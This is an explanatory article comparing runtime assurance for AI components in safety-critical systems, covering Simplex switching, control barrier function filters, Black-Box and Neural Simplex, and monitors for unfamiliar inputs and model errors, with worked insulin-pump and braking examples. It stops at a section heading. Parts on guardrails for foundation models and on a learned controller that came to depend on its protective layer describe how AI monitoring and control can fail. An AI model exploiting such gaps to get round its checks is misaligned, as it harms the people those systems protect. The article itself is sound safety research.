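# Comparing runtime assurance strategies for AI in safety-critical systems that people depend on

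## What runtime assurance is and what a comparison must measure

Runtime assurance is a set of mechanisms that keep a system within safety limits while it operates, even when nobody can fully verify one of its components. This component is often an AI model, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images, a learned controller that steers a drone, or an algorithm that sets drug doses. The stakes are highest in human-centric systems, which include a person in the control loop as a user, patient, driver or supervisor, and which can harm people if they fail.

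*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic arrangement. A capable but unverified primary controller normally runs the system. A separate mechanism monitors the system's state and the controller's commands, and replaces or alters a command that would lead to harm. The primary controller can be a human, as it was in May 2016 when a student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground collision avoidance system, which had been on the jets for less than two years, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

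Hobbs and colleagues use "runtime assurance" only for mechanisms that can change a command. Much machine-learning research instead concerns monitors, which check inputs, internal signals, outputs or system state, raise an alarm when these look hazardous, and leave the response to the rest of the system. Anyone choosing protection for a real product has to consider both.

### Why testing before release falls short

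In commercial aviation a failure counts as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would need some 114,000 years in the air to log that many, so nobody demonstrates such a rate by flying. With conventional software, engineers narrow the gap by checking the design against a specification. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give four reasons why this breaks down for learned components:

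- Developers train the model on examples instead of writing rules, so no complete statement of correct behaviour exists to check it against.
- Engineers cannot easily trace an output back through the network to a reason.
- The inputs have so many dimensions (think of every possible camera image) that no test set covers the operational design domain, the stated conditions for which the designers built the system.
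- Networks can be wrong with high confidence, so their own confidence scores are a poor warning.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment with a compact network trained to locate the runway in landing images. When tested on 2,212 synthetic images of runways absent from its training data, the network erred on about 20%, by a strict standard for how closely the predicted box must fit the runway. Engineers can use such a test to estimate how often the model errs, but not to predict which landings it will get wrong.

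Simulation and mathematical verification help because one analysis can cover infinitely many starting conditions, while a physical trial covers one. But *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) points out that the general verification problem is intractable. Researchers therefore approximate the set of behaviours a system can reach, which leaves the verification result uncertain for some uses. Designers try to make those uses improbable, but a user can still encounter one by accident. People also cause operational deviations, which are uses the designers did not plan or test.

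Runtime assurance checks whether a command is safe in the system's current state, which is a much smaller problem than establishing whether a model is safe on every input. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, accordingly treats monitoring as an extension of testing into operation. Hobbs and colleagues list the drawbacks of runtime assurance as added cost and complexity, more parts that can fail and more openings for an attacker. They advise against it where a simple controller would do the job or where engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively, and they do not think it justifies deploying a controller that nobody has any confidence in.

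### The running example: automated insulin delivery

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system has destroyed the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin causes glucose to rise, which can over time lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much insulin causes glucose to fall, and a severe low can leave a person confused or unconscious. An automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, uses a glucose sensor under the skin, a control algorithm and an insulin pump to keep blood glucose from going too high or too low.

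In the system that Ngabonziza and colleagues describe, the algorithm predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and sets a small dose every five minutes. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial products predict 30 to 60 minutes ahead, and that adjustments commonly come every five minutes. Most use model predictive control, which chooses doses by simulating their effect, often with rule-based safety limits on top. The running example assumes that a learned model makes the prediction, because that case is the hardest to verify.

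Insulin delivery is only partly automated. Most commercial systems handle the background insulin but rely on the user to announce meals, and people often misestimate the carbohydrates or don't enter them (*On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*).

In one cycle with invented numbers, the sensor reads 150 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per decilitre) at noon, and the reading is rising. The sensor measures glucose in tissue fluid, so its readings lag behind blood glucose, most noticeably after meals and during exercise, as *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* explains. Before the model runs, a monitor can check that the reading is present and that conditions lie within the operational design domain. It can also check for an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the model's training data, such as a faster rise than any in that data.

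The model then combines recent readings, recent doses and any announced meal, and predicts 190 mg/dL at 12:30. A second monitor could check the model, for instance by comparing its 11:30 forecast with the current sensor reading. This monitor is meant to detect out-of-model-scope inputs, which are inputs on which this particular model gives a wrong answer, whether they are unusual or as ordinary as a typical lunchtime.

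The algorithm uses the prediction to compute a dose, say 0.8 units. A command filter between the algorithm and the pump changes that dose only as much as needed to keep the patient safe. If 0.8 units, added to the insulin still active in the body, would later push glucose below 70 mg/dL, the filter might pass 0.5 units instead.

A backup controller acts at the same place but more drastically. After an alarm, it replaces the primary controller with something simpler that engineers trust, perhaps a fixed background insulin rate chosen by a clinician. Finding a safe fallback is harder here than for many vehicles, because a delivery robot can usually stop and wait, while a patient who makes no insulin can safely go without it only for a while.

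Finally, the pump must deliver the dose, and this step can fail. *Fully closed-loop systems* stresses that the loop depends entirely on continuous, accurate sensor data, stable communication with the pump and an intact infusion site, so the hardware needs monitors too.

The user can act at any point in the cycle by announcing a meal, refusing a correction, changing the infusion site, or switching the automation off. If there is too much insulin in the body, the user has to eat something, because the pump cannot remove insulin.

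### Safety and security

Suppose a glucose sensor drifts and reads 180 mg/dL when the true value is 90. The algorithm doses insulin for a high that does not exist, and the patient's glucose falls too low. Now suppose someone forges the same reading over the wireless link. The dose and the harm are identical, but the drift is a safety problem and the forgery is a security problem. Safety here means freedom from harm caused by faults or misuse, and security means freedom from harm caused by an adversary. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the two by intent, severity and likelihood. The distinction affects what evidence is available. Engineers can use past records to estimate how often sensors drift, but an attacker can pick the moment and the value that the monitor handles worst.

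Reliability, meaning consistent performance without errors or failures, is another separate property. A pump that delivers exactly the commanded dose for ten years is reliable, but it will also deliver a wrong dose if commanded to.

### Four outcomes and three measures

Each time a monitor accepts or rejects a case, one of four things happens.

| | The model's output is wrong | The model's output is right |
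|---|---|---|
| **Monitor raises an alarm** | Error caught (true positive) | False alarm (false positive) |
| **Monitor stays silent** | Error missed (false negative) | Correct pass (true negative) |

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that researchers have since applied to tasks as different as runway detection and, in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), perception for automated cars. Safety gain is the amount of hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard the amount that remains with the monitor in place, and availability cost the useful operation lost to its interventions. Dario and colleagues reduce them to simple shares of all *n* cases:

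- safety gain = errors caught / *n*
- residual hazard = errors missed / *n*
- availability cost = false alarms / *n*

Every error is either caught or missed, so safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the unmonitored model's error rate. In the runway experiment, a monitor that inspected the network's internal signals had a safety gain of 0.040 and a residual hazard of 0.162, which add up to the unmonitored network's error rate of 0.202. The monitor's availability cost was 0.066, or about five false alarms for every three errors caught.

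In an invented case, the insulin system makes 1,000 dose decisions, of which 50 are hazardous and 950 are fine. Monitor A is sensitive, while monitor B has a higher threshold for raising alarms. Two useless monitors, one that never raises an alarm and one that always does, mark the extremes.

| | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Correct passes | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Accuracy |
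|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alarms | 0 | 50 | 0 | 950 | 0 | 0.050 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Monitor A | 40 | 10 | 95 | 855 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 89.5% |
| Monitor B | 30 | 20 | 19 | 931 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 96.1% |
| Always alarms | 50 | 0 | 950 | 0 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.950 | 5.0% |

Accuracy, the share of decisions that the monitor gets right, is a poor measure here. Hazards are rare, so a monitor can score well while missing them, and the silent monitor has higher accuracy than monitor A. Ferreira and colleagues warn against using accuracy on unbalanced data for this reason.

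The same counts give the more familiar statistics. Monitor A's recall, the share of errors it catches, is 40/50, or 80%. Its false-positive rate is 95/950, or 10%, which can still mean frequent false alarms for the user. At one decision every five minutes, 1,000 decisions take about three and a half days. Monitor A raises 135 alarms in that time, almost 40 a day, and about 70% of them are false. Monitor B raises only 49 but misses twice as many errors. Choosing between them requires a judgment about how many needless interruptions are worth one prevented overdose.

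The simple form also counts all errors equally, whether a dose is 5% too high or ten times too high. Guerin and colleagues' general form can weight cases by their consequences for safety and for the system's task.

The simple form also assumes that catching an error is enough to prevent the harm. Coverage is stricter because it is the share of hazardous situations that the monitor detects *and* its response resolves. If the backup controller resolves only 36 of the 40 hazards that monitor A catches, recall is still 80% but coverage is 72%.

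### What else a comparison may count

Response time matters because a correct alarm can come too late. An insulin pump can easily finish its computation in five minutes, but insulin acts slowly, so detecting a meal only after glucose has risen sharply does little good. When an aircraft is heading for the ground, there are only seconds to respond.

Some otherwise attractive monitors require too much computation to be practical. Methods that run several networks, or run one network several times, for each input may need more time, memory or battery power than a small device has. Hobbs and colleagues make a similar point about aircraft, where limits on size, weight and power can favour a simple solution over an optimal one.

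Strength of evidence is harder to quantify. A mathematical proof covers every state in the model of the system, but its value depends on how closely that model matches the real system. A test score likewise depends on how closely the test data match real conditions. The test setting also matters. Ferreira and colleagues cite work in which simulating a whole system exposed safety violations that offline tests of the component had missed.

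A comparison must also measure the burden on the user. Naveed and colleagues distinguish manual, semi-automated and fully automated monitoring, and the choice among them determines how much of the monitoring people must do. Requiring an insulin user to confirm every doubtful dose may be safer in theory but exhaust the user within days.

Specialists disagree about which of these quantities should decide a comparison. Control engineers such as Hobbs and colleagues would trust a backup controller or command filter simple enough to verify, and they compare designs by what they guarantee and how rarely they interfere. Researchers who monitor the AI model itself, such as Dario and colleagues, look for unfamiliar inputs and model errors, and they compare detectors by safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. Ngabonziza and colleagues see the gap in how people use the system, so they favour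 human oversight and monitors fitted to the individual, and they compare strategies by trade-offs such as privacy against personalisation. Safety assessors start from the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and ask how much each protection adds to it.

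## The case for a trusted backup controller or command filter

Control engineers argue for this approach because the protective layer can be small. The rule that a car must always be able to stop before the obstacle ahead can be written in one line of arithmetic. If a small mechanism enforces that rule on every command, engineers can verify that mechanism instead of the neural network that drives the car.

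Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the proof does not get harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat it when they change that controller. For example, a developer could retrain an insulin-dosing model every month without redoing the proof for the layer that limits its doses. The proof also covers every command the model might issue, including commands that never came up in testing.

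The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that outside users operate over the internet, applies this reasoning to every control program they submit. The operators have no time to verify the programs, so they treat each one as a black box and filter its commands to prevent the robots from colliding.

### Switching to a backup: the Simplex architecture

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *RTAEval*, trace the approach to the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh and Sha presented in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control software on a running system. A Simplex system repeats the same steps in every control cycle:

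1. The primary controller reads the system's state and proposes a command.
2. The backup controller computes its own command for the same state.
3. A switching test predicts where the primary controller's command would take the system by the next cycle, and checks whether the backup controller could still keep the system safe from there.
4. If it could, the primary controller's command goes through. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

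The F-16's ground collision avoidance system is a Simplex design, with the pilot as the primary controller and a fixed roll and pull-up manoeuvre as the backup. The designers chose this over a manoeuvre optimised for each situation because engineers can verify it in advance and pilots know it from their training.

Most of the difficulty is in the switching test. The test must check more than whether the next state is harmless, because a moving system has momentum. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it cannot brake in time. The safe states are therefore only some of the collision-free states.

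If a car is travelling at *v* = 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, a backup controller that brakes at the car's maximum of *b* = 5 m/s² needs *v*²/2*b* = 400/10 = 40 m to stop it. If the system checks every 0.1 seconds, the car covers another 2 m before the next check, so the system must switch to the backup controller while the obstacle is still about 42 m away. This assumes the primary controller holds the car's speed between checks. If it could accelerate at 3 m/s², the car would reach 20.3 m/s and need 41.2 m to stop, and the threshold would rise to about 43 m.

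The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose engineers have found a set of collision-free states that the system never leaves while the backup controller is in charge. For the car, this set is every combination of distance and speed in which the distance is at least *v*²/2*b*. If the car starts inside the set and the switching test rejects every command that would take it outside, the car is still inside after one cycle, and by the same reasoning after every later cycle. The guarantee depends on a correct backup controller, a correct test and a safe start, but it holds whatever the primary controller does.

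### How the test decides when to switch

For the car, a formula describes the safe set. For a more complicated system, engineers may not find a formula, or may find one that covers only a small part of the safe states. The alternative is to simulate the backup controller in every cycle, starting from the predicted next state, and check that it keeps the system safe. Because the simulation covers a limited time, it must end in a state that engineers already know to be safe indefinitely. A car can end at rest, while a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, can end in a holding circle clear of obstacles. This requires more onboard computation, and the forecast becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs.

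A single simulation assumes one value for a car's braking, but real braking varies with load, tyres and road surface. Reachability analysis instead computes a set containing every state the system could reach within a given time, for all values of the unknowns within stated bounds. If braking could range from 4 to 5 m/s², a car at 20 m/s would need 40 to 50 m to stop, and the switch would have to act by the time the car is about 52 m from an obstacle. Nobody can compute the exact reachable set for most systems, so the software computes a larger set that is sure to contain it. If the larger set stays clear of every obstacle, so does the real system. If it touches one, the real system may be able to hit that obstacle, or the overlap may exist only because the computed set is larger than the exact one.

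Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, built such a test for one-tenth-scale model racing cars. Twenty times a second, the software projects the primary controller's command one second ahead and encloses the car's possible positions in a chain of boxes. It switches to the backup controller if a box touches a wall, an obstacle or the boxes it has drawn around another car. The software has 25 milliseconds for each check. It starts with coarse boxes, then halves the time step and repeats the calculation for as long as time allows, which removes some false alarms. Unlike the textbook test, this one never checks whether the backup controller could recover. It relies instead on the one-second horizon, which the team chose based on how long the cars took to stop.

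A Simplex system also needs a rule for handing control back. In the early designs, the primary controller stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. Handing control back as soon as the test passes can make the system switch back and forth. The car in the example would brake at 42 m for one cycle, pass the test, release the brakes, fail the test and brake again. This chatter wears out actuators and jolts passengers. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) avoid it on a small simulated rover by using different thresholds for switching to the backup controller and switching back. At the rover's top speed, the backup controller takes over when an obstacle is about 0.41 m away, and it returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away.

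### Adjusting the command: filters and control barrier functions

A command filter has no moment of takeover. It computes how much safety margin is left and lets the primary controller use up that margin only gradually. For the car, the margin is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle. The margin is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. A function like this is a control barrier function if some available command can always stop it from falling too fast. The rule for "too fast" here is d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*h*, with a rate constant of 1 per second. The car may use up its margin at no more than 100% of the current value per second, so the permitted rate shrinks towards zero as the margin does.

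This rule becomes a limit on acceleration in two steps. The distance shrinks at rate *v*, and an acceleration *a* lengthens the stopping distance at rate *va*/*b*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *va*/*b*. Setting this to be at least −*h* and solving for *a* gives

*a* ≤ *b*(*h*/*v* − 1)

The table applies the limit to a car that is still travelling at 20 m/s, next to what the Simplex switch would do.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin *h* | Filter's limit on acceleration | Simplex switch |
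|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | at most +5 m/s² | no action |
| 60 m | 20 m | no speeding up | no action |
| 50 m | 10 m | brake at 2.5 m/s² or more | no action |
| 42 m | 2 m | brake at 4.5 m/s² or more | full braking |
| 40 m | 0 m | full braking, 5 m/s² | full braking |

If the primary controller is set to hold 20 m/s, the filter starts to act at 60 m and the switch at 42 m, 0.9 seconds later. The switch then goes from no braking to full braking in a single cycle. With the filter, the car would already have slowed to about 19.5 m/s by 50 m, where it would be braking at about 1.9 m/s². The filter would never command full braking while any margin remained. It therefore intervenes earlier and for longer than the switch, but more gently. Designers can adjust this balance through the rate constant. The filter would start to act at 50 m with a constant of 2 per second and at 44 m with 5 per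 second, and would then brake harder.

Hobbs and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated two switching and two filtering designs on a vehicle that accelerated towards a barrier. The two switching designs behaved almost identically to each other, as did the two filters, and the filters were slightly more cautious than the switching designs.

With several controls and several safety rules, the filter solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle to find the command closest to the primary controller's request that satisfies every rule. The guarantee requires that every safe state has a permitted command and that the command directly affects the margin's rate of change. The car meets the first condition because full braking keeps the margin constant. Distance alone would not meet the second, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. Blood glucose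 alone would not meet it either, because insulin acts slowly. A filter for an insulin pump therefore needs a margin that counts the insulin still active in the body.

One advantage of a filter is that it doesn't always need a backup controller. Hobbs and colleagues note that a filter can work without one if engineers can write the safe set as a formula, although they still recommend a backup in case the optimisation finds no solution.

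*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) aims to make a switching design behave more smoothly by letting the two controllers share control. The classic architecture gives one controller a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0, while this design lets the weights vary. But blending needs its own safety argument. If the primary controller steers left around a tree and the backup controller steers right, the average of the two commands steers straight into the tree.

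### Black-Box Simplex: checking plans instead of proving the backup

The classic design needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe. For systems with linear dynamics and linear safety limits, a standard calculation produces one. Other systems have no direct method, and the controllers that work best in practice are often the hardest to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that removes the need for a proven backup controller by doing the verification while the system runs.

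In this design, the backup controller proposes a whole plan in each cycle. The plan begins with the primary controller's command and continues with the backup controller's own commands. A car's plan, for example, might be to accelerate for one cycle and then brake to a stop. A decision module simulates the plan. If the plan keeps the system safe throughout and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely, the module stores it and executes its first command. Otherwise, the module discards it and executes the next command of the last plan that passed, which for the car would be to start braking.

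The proof is again by induction. If the system starts with a safe plan and the module accepts only safe plans, the module always holds a safe plan, even if both controllers are wrong. If a check runs out of time, the module can safely continue with the stored plan. A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but it would be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which shows that the primary controller keeps full control under three conditions: its commands always leave a safe plan available, the backup controller always finds such a plan, and the module accepts every safe plan.

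Their harder test used simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The backup controller consisted of neural networks that approximate a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. That system was designed for two aircraft, and the team extended it to larger groups. With three aircraft, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other under the networks alone, well under the 500 feet that defines a near collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while under Black-Box Simplex they passed at 1,600 feet, so their courses were disturbed less. With fifteen aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet.

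A margin of half a foot shows both how precisely the method can use the available space and how much it depends on the simulation. The module checked the aircraft plans against a model without wind or sensor error, so the figures hold for that model. In a separate study with seven simulated robots, the team added bounded errors to the positions and movements, and computing the reachable sets took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. Aircraft require more computation. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, but it would run less than four times faster than real time if one computer had to simulate fifteen in turn. Faster code would help, and a slow check reduces performance, not safety.

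### Neural Simplex: letting the AI learn from its mistakes

Since the guarantee does not depend on the primary controller, the primary controller can change while the system runs. Phan and colleagues use this to retrain a neural network during operation. When the network generates a command from which the backup controller could not recover, the backup controller takes over and the network keeps generating commands in the background. Software simulates the effects of those commands and trains the network on the results, with a heavy penalty for each unrecoverable command.

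They tried this on the simulated rover, which had to reach a target in a field of obstacles. The backup controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. They then tested the network from 1,000 starting points without protection. After retraining, the number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970, and the number in which the network proposed an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8. About 71,000 updates during operation helped more than extending the original training by three million samples, presumably because the updates came from situations the rover actually encountered.

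Their second case study was an artificial pancreas. Its backup controller turns the pump off, the most cautious action available. The switching test simulates the patient with the pump off after the network's proposed dose, and rejects the dose if glucose would still fall below 4 mmol/L (about 72 mg/dL). The team deliberately undertrained the network. On its own, the network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterward. The simulations used a simplified linear model of one patient's physiology, so they are far from a clinical result, but they show that the architecture can be applied to the running example.

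Phan and colleagues also found a hazard in training an AI behind a protective layer. They trained some pole-balancing controllers on the safe commands that the layer substituted for unrecoverable ones, and penalised others for their own unrecoverable commands. In tests from 1,000 starting positions, the controllers trained on substitutes issued an unrecoverable command every time and the penalised ones never did, whichever of two learning algorithms was used. An AI can therefore come to depend on a protective layer that keeps its errors out of the training process.

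### ASTM F3269: several backups under one switch

A real product can usually cause harm in more than one way. ASTM F3269, a standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft, extends the Simplex architecture to several backup controllers at the same level, with one switch that chooses among them. An aircraft might have separate backup controllers for avoiding other aircraft, avoiding the ground and staying out of restricted airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe the first edition as the first ASTM standard of its kind and see it as a near-term way to certify controllers that existing methods cannot. The second edition also allows command filters.

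Runtime assurance is harder when two dangers arise together. One experimental design, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. That keeps each part simple to verify, but the aircraft may climb away from the ground straight into restricted airspace. A single integrated system that searches for a manoeuvre within all the limits at once performs better, but it costs much more and takes much longer to develop. Insulin delivery has a similar conflict, because suspending insulin to prevent low blood sugar can cause high blood sugar hours later.

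These designs can include other monitors besides the safety monitor. A failure monitor stops the system from acting on a dead or stale sensor signal. An interlock monitor blocks the backup controller when its action would be dangerous. The F-16's system, for example, must not pull up during aerial refuelling.

### How control engineers compare designs

Hobbs and colleagues propose four measures for comparing protective layers on the same primary controller:

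- how long the layer is in control
- how much it changes the commands
- whether it acts only near the edge of the safe set
- how large that safe set is

The measures can rank the designs differently. In the braking example, the switch intervenes for less time, while the filter makes smaller changes to the command. Using any of the four also assumes that the designs are safe, and none includes missed hazards. Engineers who have a proof of safety see no need to count missed hazards, so they compare how much freedom each design leaves the primary controller.

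Miller and colleagues built RTAEval because there was no common software framework for comparing switching tests. A user defines a scenario (the vehicle, its primary and backup controllers, the unsafe regions and the starting conditions) and plugs in different tests. The software records each test's computing time, the distance to the unsafe regions, the time to collision, the share of time each controller was in charge and the number of switches. The paper has three scenarios: a car following another on a straight road, aircraft avoiding a building and one another in two dimensions, and aircraft avoiding the ground in three dimensions.

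They compared a test that simulates a single future with one that computes reachable sets. The results they tabulate are all running times.

| Scenario | Single simulation, average per decision | Reachable sets, average per decision |
|---|---|---|
| One car behind a leader | 0.07 ms | 1.71 ms |
| One aircraft near a building | 4.99 ms | 37.10 ms |
| Ten aircraft near a building | 49.77 ms | 114.08 ms |
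| One aircraft near the ground | 6.08 ms | 47.65 ms |

The scenarios advance in steps of 50 milliseconds. With ten aircraft, the reachable-set test took more than twice that long for each decision, so on that computer it could not have kept up with a real system. The simpler test could barely keep up. The paper has no table of how close the vehicles came to danger under each test, so readers can't weigh the benefit of the more rigorous test against the extra computing time. Miller and colleagues left command filters for future work, so the paper doesn't compare switching with filtering either.

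The study with model racing cars did measure collisions. In simulation, Musau and colleagues tested three primary controllers: one that follows a fixed path, a neural network that steers from camera images, and one that heads for the widest gap. Each drove at three speeds, with and without obstacles, and with two sizes of field of competing cars. That makes twelve settings, with five one-minute runs in each. Adding up their results gives these totals:

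| Primary controller | Runs with collisions, unprotected | Runs with collisions, with Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Camera-based neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Protection eliminated the path follower's collisions and prevented most of the network's, but it made the gap follower's results worse. All ten of the gap follower's collisions under Simplex came at the lowest speed, 0.5 m/s, in two settings where it had not collided without protection. The paper's discussion does not mention this reversal. It may be because the backup controller, a version of the gap follower limited to 0.3 m/s, made the car a slow obstacle for opponents driving at 0.5 m/s.

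The result does not refute the theory, because nobody had verified this backup controller. Musau and colleagues say they assumed it was safe so they could study the switching test. But the result does show how much the protection depends on the backup controller, and that adding an unproven one can do harm. They later eliminated all collisions by extending the forecast well beyond one second, but this left the backup controller in charge much more of the time.

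NASA researchers compare designs by what engineers can prove about them. Hobbs and colleagues ask how the checker itself can be verified. Slagel, White and colleagues answer in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (2024) with a general proof in PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They describe the Simplex architecture in abstract form, treating the primary controller as a black box that can be an AI model. Engineers then fill in the details of their own system, and its safety properties follow from the general proof. The worked example is an automatic braking system for a vehicle.

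Slagel and colleagues' follow-up, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (2024), applies the framework to unmanned aircraft and derives how often the sensors must deliver readings for the guarantee to hold. In the braking example, a car that checked its distance every half second instead of every tenth of a second would travel 10 m between checks, so the switch would have to act by 50 m instead of 42 m. A formal proof reveals such requirements during design, when a team can still choose a faster sensor.

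### What the guarantee depends on

The protective layer depends on accurate measurements of the system's state. If the car's distance sensor reads 3 m too high, the switch acts when the sensor reads 42 m but the true distance is 39 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s. The mathematics is still correct, but the position it uses is wrong. If the layer gets its distances from the same AI perception system it is meant to guard against, an undetected perception error makes both fail. An insulin pump's filter depends on its glucose sensor in the same way.

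It also needs an accurate model of how the system moves. On a wet road where braking slows the car at only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop. The switch that acts at 42 m would let the car hit the obstacle at 8 m/s. With the filter, which has been slowing the car since 60 m, the car would still hit the obstacle, but at a little under 5 m/s. Acting early gives some tolerance for a wrong model, but it doesn't restore the guarantee.

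Engineers can restore it by putting bounds on the errors and planning for the worst case, but the backup controller then quickly takes over more of the driving. Musau and colleagues ran more than 6,000 one-minute experiments on the effects of uncertainty. When the software knew the car's position and physical parameters exactly, the neural network drove 80% of the time. This fell to 56% with 25% uncertainty about the parameters, and to 38% with 45% uncertainty. When the software had to estimate the position from sensors, the corresponding shares were 77%, 52% and under 2%. In that last case, the backup controller did almost all the driving, so there was little point in having the AI on board.

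The proof also covers only the human behaviour that the designers allowed for. The racing software assumed that opponents would keep to their present course for the next second. If another driver swerves into the car's path, there may be no command that avoids a collision, in which case neither a backup controller nor a filter can help. A patient who eats or exercises without recording it in the pump changes the dynamics in a similar way.

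Finally, a safe backup must exist. In the artificial pancreas of Phan and colleagues, turning the pump off counts as safe only because the switching test checks for low glucose but not high glucose. A complete safety rule would limit both. This would shrink the safe set and require the backup controller to dose insulin correctly, which is much of the problem the AI was meant to solve. The approach is most convincing where a simple action stays safe long enough to fix the fault.

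This condition is most difficult to meet for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) argues that existing safeguards for these models reduce risk in practice but provide no enforceable guarantees. Training on human preferences changes what a model tends to say, and prompts cannot ensure that a model follows them. Separate classifiers that screen inputs and outputs miss harms outside their categories. Some decoding methods do guarantee the form of the output, such as valid code in a given format, but nothing beyond form. In Simplex terms, these systems have neither a certified operating region nor a verified fallback for when they leave it.

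Most of these safeguards also judge one message at a time, so they can miss a problem that develops over several turns. Ramnauth and colleagues give the example of a mental-health assistant instructed to recommend professional help when a user may be at risk of self-harm. It may fail to do so when the signs build up gradually, even though no single reply looks wrong. They propose treating the whole conversation as a trajectory, with a second model that checks each candidate reply against explicit constraints and can block it, request another or redirect the conversation. They have used this design for small talk, for autism therapy at home and for calming pupils in schools.

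They do not claim a formal guarantee for it, because the observer can only estimate the state of the conversation and social norms are hard to define exactly. No equation predicts how a distressed person will respond to the next sentence, so nobody can compute the equivalent of a stopping distance. There is also no obvious equivalent of the brake, since a distressed user may take silence or a stock refusal as a dismissal.

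## The case for monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs and model errors

A braking rule protects a car only if the car correctly locates the obstacle. Many systems rely on a neural network to do this from camera images, and often there is no simple, independent way to check the network's output. Researchers who monitor AI models therefore try to detect when that output is likely to be wrong.

Ferreira and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two machines. A factory robot must not hit people, and engineers can turn this into a rule by comparing the robot's braking distance with its distance from the nearest object, measured by a laser. A car's emergency braking system must identify the object, because it should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser can't distinguish the two, and a car that stopped for everything would be of little use. A camera image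 contains the missing information, but nobody can write a rule about raw pixels that separates pedestrians from vehicles, so the designers used a neural network.

The right answer is also unknown while the system runs. An insulin monitor can at least compare earlier forecasts with later sensor readings, but a pedestrian detector has no such delayed check. Naveed and colleagues note that engineers often have to use changes in the data as a proxy for the model's performance.

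Some tasks allow a partial check of a model's output. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, a 2025 paper, describes a network that locates a runway's corners in images and a test of whether those corners fit the runway's known shape. The test doesn't need the corners' true positions, but it would miss errors that happen to fit the shape. It also depends on a fixed shape, which pedestrians don't have.

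### Three families of monitor

Dario and colleagues divide monitors by the kind of problem they detect.

| Family | What it detects | What it examines | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Conditions outside the operational design domain | Mostly readings from other sensors, such as position | Before the model |
| OOD monitor | Inputs unlike the training data | The input itself | Before the model |
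| OMS monitor | Signs that this model is wrong | The model's internal signals or output | During or after the model's calculation |

A system may need all three because the problems don't always occur together. A landing network can read an unusual image correctly, and it can fail on a typical image taken from the right position in good light.

This use of "OOD" is narrower than the usual one. Many methods published as OOD detection inspect the network's internal signals, and Dario and colleagues count these as OMS monitoring. They do so because an unusual internal signal can come from an unusual image or from the network misreading an ordinary one, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two cases. They also want researchers to score OMS monitors by whether the model was wrong, regardless of where the image came from.

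### ODD monitors: rules for operating conditions

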